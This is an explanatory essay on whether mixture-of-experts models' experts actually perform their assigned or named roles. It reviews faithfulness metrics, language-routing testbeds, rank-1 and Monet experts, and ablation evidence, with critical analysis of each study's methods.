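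Assigned roles are a reliable standard for checking explanations only if the experts actually perform them. When training only encourages an expert to specialise, its designers' label for it also needs to be tested.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that combine several kinds of input. One task is to predict a film's genre from its poster and a plot summary. Some information is unique to one input, such as a murder that only the summary mentions, and some is redundant, as when both inputs feature cowboys. Other information is synergistic, meaning that it comes only from the combination. For example, a cheerful poster and a grim plot might together suggest a dark comedy.

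With two inputs, such as a poster and a summary, the model has four experts: one for what is unique to the poster, one for what is unique to the summary, one for redundancy and one for synergy. All four run on every example, and the router sets each one's weight. To encourage these roles, training sometimes replaces one input with random noise. The poster expert's output should change when noise replaces the poster and stay the same when noise replaces the summary. Whichever input is replaced, the redundancy expert's output should stay the same and the synergy expert's should change.

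This training doesn't stop the experts from representing examples in much the same way. Kim and colleagues suspected that such overlap makes explanations less faithful, so they added a penalty for it. They tried three penalties, including one based on centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(Z_i, Z_j) = \frac{\lVert Z_i^{\top} Z_j \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_i^{\top} Z_i \rVert_F\,\lVert Z_j^{\top} Z_j \rVert_F}$$

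Each row of $Z_i$ is expert $i$'s internal vector for one example, minus the batch average, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when two experts' vectors form the same pattern across the examples, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other, and 0 when the vectors are uncorrelated.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

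The explanations that Kim and colleagues evaluated rank the features of an input, such as the patches of an image, by their importance to the prediction. To measure faithfulness, they removed features and observed the model's score for the class it had originally predicted:

$$\text{Comp}(x) = \hat{y}_t(x) - \hat{y}_t(x_{\text{masked}}), \qquad \text{Suff}(x) = \hat{y}_t(x) - \hat{y}_t(x_{\text{kept}})$$

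Here $\hat{y}_t$ is that score, $x_{\text{masked}}$ is the input with the highest-ranked features replaced by average values, and $x_{\text{kept}}$ is the input with all the other features replaced by average values. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should do badly without the features that mattered, and sufficiency should be low, because those features should be nearly enough on their own.

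Suppose a model is 90% confident that a picture of an app shows a login screen, and an explanation ranks the picture's 100 patches. Masking the ten highest-ranked patches lowers the model's confidence to 55%, so comprehensiveness is 35 points. Keeping only those ten gives 70%, so sufficiency is 20 points. Confidence would drop somewhat with any ten patches, so we compare these scores with those for ten random patches. If masking ten random patches gives 84% and keeping only ten random patches gives 30%, random choice scores 6 points on comprehensiveness and 60 on sufficiency. The explanation beats random choice by 29 points on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and by 40 on sufficiency, where lower is better.

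Kim and colleagues report these gaps, combined over five masking levels from 5% to 25%. They trained four versions of the model on ENRICO, a collection of app screens that the model classifies from a screenshot and an outline of the layout:

| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor overlap penalty | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Roles only | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Overlap penalty only (CKA) | 17.53 | 10.01 |
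| Roles and overlap penalty | 29.05 | 16.17 |

Assigning roles did not make explanations more faithful by either measure. The model with roles alone scored below the plain model, although the difference in comprehensiveness could be noise, given three training runs per version and a standard deviation of 2.94 points. The combination scored much higher, but its runs varied more, with a standard deviation of 11.44. A t-test comparing the published averages for roles alone and the combination gives $p \approx 0.13$.

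The way the researchers chose the penalty's strength also favours the combination. They tried 18 strengths, discarded any that lowered accuracy too much, and kept the one with the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data. They then measured the gap again on separate test data, which removes luck in the choice of examples but not luck in training, because they used the same trained networks both times. If the penalty had no effect and all 18 strengths passed the accuracy check, the best of the 18 three-run averages would still beat a typical one by about 3 points with the smaller standard deviation, or 12 with the larger. The reported improvement over roles alone is about 16 points.

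All three versions of the penalty improved both measures on all three datasets, but less overlap did not reliably mean more faithfulness. On MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, the version that left the least overlap (a CKA of 0.128) improved comprehensiveness the least.

Using the measures to compare models also has problems. A screen with patches of average colour is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may occur because the input is unfamiliar. The random baseline accounts for the unfamiliarity that any masking would cause, but masking the most distinctive patches could cause more.

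A comprehensiveness score also depends on how many features the model uses. Even with perfect explanations, masking the ten top-ranked patches removes only a tenth of the evidence from a model that draws equally on 100 patches, but all of it from a model that relies on five. The second model's explanation therefore gets a far higher score. On ENRICO, adding the penalty to the model with roles raised the damage from masking top-ranked features from 19.0 to 35.2 points, while the damage from random masking hardly changed (5.8 to 6.2). Either better explanations or a model that had come to rely on fewer features would produce this result.

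Most importantly, the scores measure how well the explanation ranks input features, not whether the experts' names are accurate. The explanation could rank every patch correctly even if the "synergy" expert did nothing synergistic. The same penalty raised the comprehensiveness gap from 20.24 to 28.97 in a standard mixture-of-experts model with no assigned roles.

### When the correct role is known

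Kim and colleagues tested the experts' names more directly in a second experiment, using artificial data with two inputs for which they knew what determined the correct answer. In one setting the answer depended only on the first input, and in another only on the second. In the redundant setting both inputs carried the same signal, and in the synergistic setting the answer depended on a combination of the two, such as XOR. They measured the average weight that the router gave the expert whose role matched the setting. A router that weighted the four experts equally would give that expert 25%.

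| What determines the answer | Roles only | Roles and overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Second input | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| The combination (synergy) | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Either input (redundancy) | 26.2% | 39.6% |

With roles alone, the experts' names did not predict how the model routed even the simplest possible examples. The matching expert received 24% of the weight on average, about what it would get if routing did not depend on the roles. When the task required only synergy, the synergy expert received less than an equal share.

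The penalty helped in all four settings, but the synergy expert received only 27% of the weight, leaving 73% for three experts whose names don't fit the task. The results include no measure of variation between runs, and the strength of the penalty differed between settings. It would also help to know how much weight each expert received in the settings that did not match its role. If the redundancy expert received about 40% in every setting, its 39.6% on redundant data would not be evidence that the routing reflects its role.

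The expert names in this model are function claims, since each describes what an expert should extract from the inputs. The training objective encourages those functions but does not guarantee them. The tests on artificial data examine selection but do not settle the function claims, because the weight an expert receives does not show what it outputs. Kim and colleagues removed input features but not experts, so they did not test dependence or exclusivity.

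### Languages as known domains

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) chose training text that divides cleanly instead of assigning roles to experts. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, languages that mostly use different scripts. Their basic model has a single mixture-of-experts layer that selects 4 of 32 experts for each token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

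Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that enforces this division by setting the scores of experts not assigned to a token's language to minus infinity. Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and many names, appear in every language. To identify these, they trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token with no context. Tokens that the classifier labeled correctly and confidently had to go to their language's experts, and the router could send the rest anywhere.

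The model performed best when about half of the tokens had to follow the language rule and worst when all of them did. So even with text chosen to suit language experts, sending every Arabic token to an Arabic expert was a bad design. With the half-and-half split, the reference router beat every learned router that Falke and colleagues tried, so it is a reasonable standard for comparison, though a better division of the tokens may exist.

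Two measures then compare learned routers with this standard:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{Utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

$E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of all tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the fraction that go to expert $i$ and come from language $d$. If 70% of an expert's tokens are Arabic, 20% Hebrew and 10% Thai, it contributes 0.7 to the purity average. If four experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, utilisation is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10, or 80%. With eight languages of equal size, a router that ignored language would have a purity of about 12.5%. (The paper gives the minimum as $1/E$, about 3%, but an expert's largest language can't account for less than an eighth of its tokens.)

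Purity counts only the tokens that the classifier could place confidently without context. A fixed table like those of Roller and colleagues could therefore score close to 100% by sending each script to its own experts. A high score shows that the router separates the vocabularies of the eight languages, but not that it recognises the languages. Purity also doesn't measure how much of a language goes to other experts, so an expert that receives a handful of Thai tokens and nothing else counts as perfectly pure.

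Falke and colleagues used the two measures to test whether the range of text over which developers balance the load determines if specialised experts appear. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it does, but had not trained models to check. Falke's group trained 98 versions of the small model, with four balancing methods and a range of strengths, and balanced the load over anything from one sequence to all 64 in a batch. Each sequence contained only one language.

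When load was balanced over one sequence, purity rose only as utilisation fell, as the theory predicts, but models balanced over many sequences could have both high purity and high utilisation. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences. Limiting how many tokens an expert may process, and dropping the excess, also reduced purity.

One part of the selection claim must hold for the reference router, because Falke and colleagues wrote the rule that assigns language-specific tokens to experts. For learned routers, the testbed measures how closely routing follows language. The researchers did not remove experts or examine their outputs, so they did not test the other three claims.

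### Experts with one direction of output

A designer can also make experts easier to read by making them simpler. In the models of Ternovtsii and Bilak, each of the 8,192 experts has rank 1, which means that it reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back:

$$E_i(x) = u_i \, \text{SiLU}(d_i^{\top} x)$$

The vector $d_i$ determines what the expert responds to, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes on large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The output is a multiple of the same vector $u_i$ for every token. One can find out what an expert promotes by calculating how much $u_i$ would raise the score of each word in the vocabulary. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another in a middle layer promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

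Ternovtsii and Bilak's results contradict their claim that these experts are "monosemantic by construction", meaning that the design gives each one a single meaning. They inspected the top ten words for every expert and found that only about 15% of experts had words from one coherent category. They classed 65% as moderately polysemantic, with top words that had several unrelated meanings. The rest mostly absorbed common tokens or turned one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into endings. The architecture guarantees each expert only a single direction, which can promote unrelated words such as "court" and "banana" together.

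Choosing experts by cosine similarity was supposed to make the router readable too. The router converts each hidden state into a position in a space of 64 dimensions, where every expert also has a position. The experts whose directions are closest to the token's run. To steer the model, Ternovtsii and Bilak moved the token's position towards a chosen expert:

$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c_i}{\lVert p + \lambda c_i \rVert}$$

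where $p$ is the token's position, $c_i$ the expert's, and $\lambda$ the strength. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. The median increase for a geographic expert was 56%. Among categories they tested less thoroughly, the effects ranged from 84% for small numbers to 3% for social words such as "family" and "team".

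The steered expert may not cause the whole effect, because moving the token also brings it closer to other nearby experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak noticed this problem when they steered towards two experts in the same layer. The increase for time words fell from 567% to 41%, because each shift changed the scores of every expert in the layer. When they combined experts from different layers, the increase was 513%.

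Suppression is more specific, since it blocks a single expert:

| Expert's category | Change in the probability of its words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Geography | −23.2% |
| Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is weak evidence that the first two results were selective. Only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on any token, so a random expert would usually not have been running. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompt would be a fairer control. The two results near zero came from experts that the router rarely selected on the test prompts, so a correct description of what an expert writes did not mean that the model depended on that expert on those prompts.

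Ternovtsii and Bilak also replaced the geographic expert's output vector with another. The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. This is good evidence for the claim about the expert's function, because the intervention changed the expert's output without changing whether it was selected.

They then repeated the interventions in a similar model with an ordinary linear router. Steering towards a geographic expert raised the probability of geographic words by up to 293%, compared with up to 107% for time words with the cosine router. Steering therefore doesn't require cosine routing, though the figures don't show which router is easier to steer, because the word categories differ. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that the advantage of cosine routing is transparency, because a researcher can find the right expert by inspecting positions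 rather than running prompts. However, they built their dictionary of expert meanings from the output vectors $u_i$, without using the positions. If the experts in the linear model also have rank 1, a dictionary built the same way should work there.

### A quarter of a million experts

Another way to make experts narrower is to use many more of them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built the *Monet* language models with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they form each expert by pairing a part from one set of 512 with a part from a second set of 512. Every part therefore belongs to 512 experts, whereas each expert in OLMoE has its own block of weights.

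With so many experts, narrow specialisation is possible, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Park and colleagues show two experts that respond to the fragment "Bay", one in "Bayesian" and the other, which they title "Bay Areas", in "Bay Area". But in seven of the ten examples they list for the second expert, the token is "Water", from phrases such as "San Diego County Water Authority" and "El Paso Water". The expert seems to respond to something like regional bodies, especially water agencies, and the title describes only three of the examples. Purpose-built experts can apparently be given plausible but inaccurate labels too.

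The removal tests are more convincing than the labels. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other. They then removed all of a subject's experts and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Averaged over their published results, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in the targeted subject and 0.2 points in the others. The drop in the targeted subject ranged from 5.5 points in chemistry to 0.8 in law and 0.4 in the catch-all category "Other".

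The version of the model that Park and colleagues appear to have used answers about 35% of these questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The 2.7-point drop after removal is therefore roughly a quarter of the model's margin over chance.

A version trained on code showed much larger effects on its score, the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts works.

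| Language whose experts they removed | Change in that language | Largest drop in another |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −2.9 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −3.0 |
| Java | −20.4 | −5.3 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −2.5 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −3.5 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −3.1 |

Under Salomone's rule, removing a group of experts may damage another job at most a third as much as the group's own. Five of the six groups stay within that limit, and JavaScript slightly exceeds it at 34%. Park and colleagues did not report results for random groups of the same size, which the other half of the rule requires, but removing random experts would be unlikely to damage one language so much more than the others. These removals directly test dependence and exclusivity, at least among the languages they tried.

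Park and colleagues removed experts whose routing scores correlated with toxicity. On prompts likely to provoke toxic text, removing 4.1% of experts reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general tests. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56%, with a small loss. This is a warning for auditors, because more than half of those prompts could still produce toxic text without the experts most associated with it.

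For comparison, Park and colleagues looked for subject experts in OLMoE. Under the rule they had used for Monet, no expert qualified for any subject. They instead removed the most active expert for each subject, which also hurt performance on other subjects. Because both the model and the selection rule changed, the comparison can't show how much of Monet's selectivity comes from its architecture. But it does suggest that a method that identifies subject experts in Monet may find none in an ordinary model.

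### Four experts named after brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of trained language models into four experts, named Language, Logic, Social and World after networks in the human brain. They then trained the models in three stages. First, they trained each expert for its role on a small set of selected examples. Next, they trained only the router, using the same examples, to choose the right expert. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large set of general instructions.

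The experts can drift from their roles in the last stage, so the design guarantees none of the four claims. But the roles seem to have partly survived. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that arithmetic went mainly to the Logic expert and questions about other people's thoughts to the Social expert. The Language expert was active in the early layers whatever the subject. Removing the Logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the Social expert slightly raised them. On two broader collections of tasks, some groups of tasks depended on separate experts and others on several at once.

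These results support selection and dependence for mathematics. They give weaker support for exclusivity because the broader collections showed overlap. The name "Logic" also covers far more than the mathematics problems tested.

Neuroscientists locate a brain network by comparing activity during two tasks, only one of which needs the ability in question. As another check, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied such comparisons to the units inside their model. The comparison for language mostly picked out units in the Language expert, and the one for demanding reasoning picked out units in the Logic expert. But in an earlier account of the work, they reported that the comparison for understanding other minds did not find units in the Social expert. They suspected that it used too few test examples. That may be right, but the same result would occur if the Social expert's computation did not match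 its name.

### Carrying results over to ordinary models

Falke and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether findings from small, purpose-built models apply elsewhere, and it is mixed. On the eight languages, models that combined high purity with high utilisation predicted text better (a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction error). When they trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of training text, the correlation with error on that text was only −0.28, so dividing tokens cleanly by language was much less closely tied to performance there.

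They also trained a model 35 times larger on Dolma3 and found that balancing over more sequences again lowered the prediction error. They attribute this to better specialisation, which is a reasonable explanation, but they did not measure specialisation in the larger models. Measuring purity requires known domains, which Dolma3 lacks, so they reported only prediction error and utilisation. Utilisation was about 96% however many sequences they balanced over.

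In an eight-layer version of the testbed, specialisation also varied with depth. The first mixture-of-experts layer showed little, and the last showed more than any of the single-layer models. Ordinary models have dozens of layers, so we can't predict from the single-layer results how specialised any particular layer will be.

Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim beyond their own scale of 76 to 84 million parameters. Another obstacle, besides size, is that an expert in OLMoE combines the output vectors of 1,024 neurons, so there is no single $u_i$ to read. The largest version of Monet has 4.1 billion parameters and averages 51.1% on eight general tests, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary network of similar size. Models built for readability can therefore be fairly large without losing much performance, but this doesn't make the experts in existing models any more readable.

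Results about methods should carry over to real models better than findings about experts, particularly when a method fails. If a labelling procedure gets the roles wrong in a model with eight clearly separated languages, we have little reason to trust it on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Passing would be weaker evidence, because real models have less obvious divisions. Falke and colleagues used the known roles to grade routers, not explanations, but their reference models are well suited to testing whether the procedures of Herbst and Lasy produce descriptions that name the right languages. Removing each language's four experts would also provide the check missing from Salomone's test.

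A harder version could add Persian, which is written in Arabic script, to separate language from script. The reference router would send Persian and Arabic to the same experts in one model and to different experts in another. A good method should describe the experts by script in the first model and by language in the second. A method that labeled the experts "Arabic" in both models would give a plausible label without detecting the rule.
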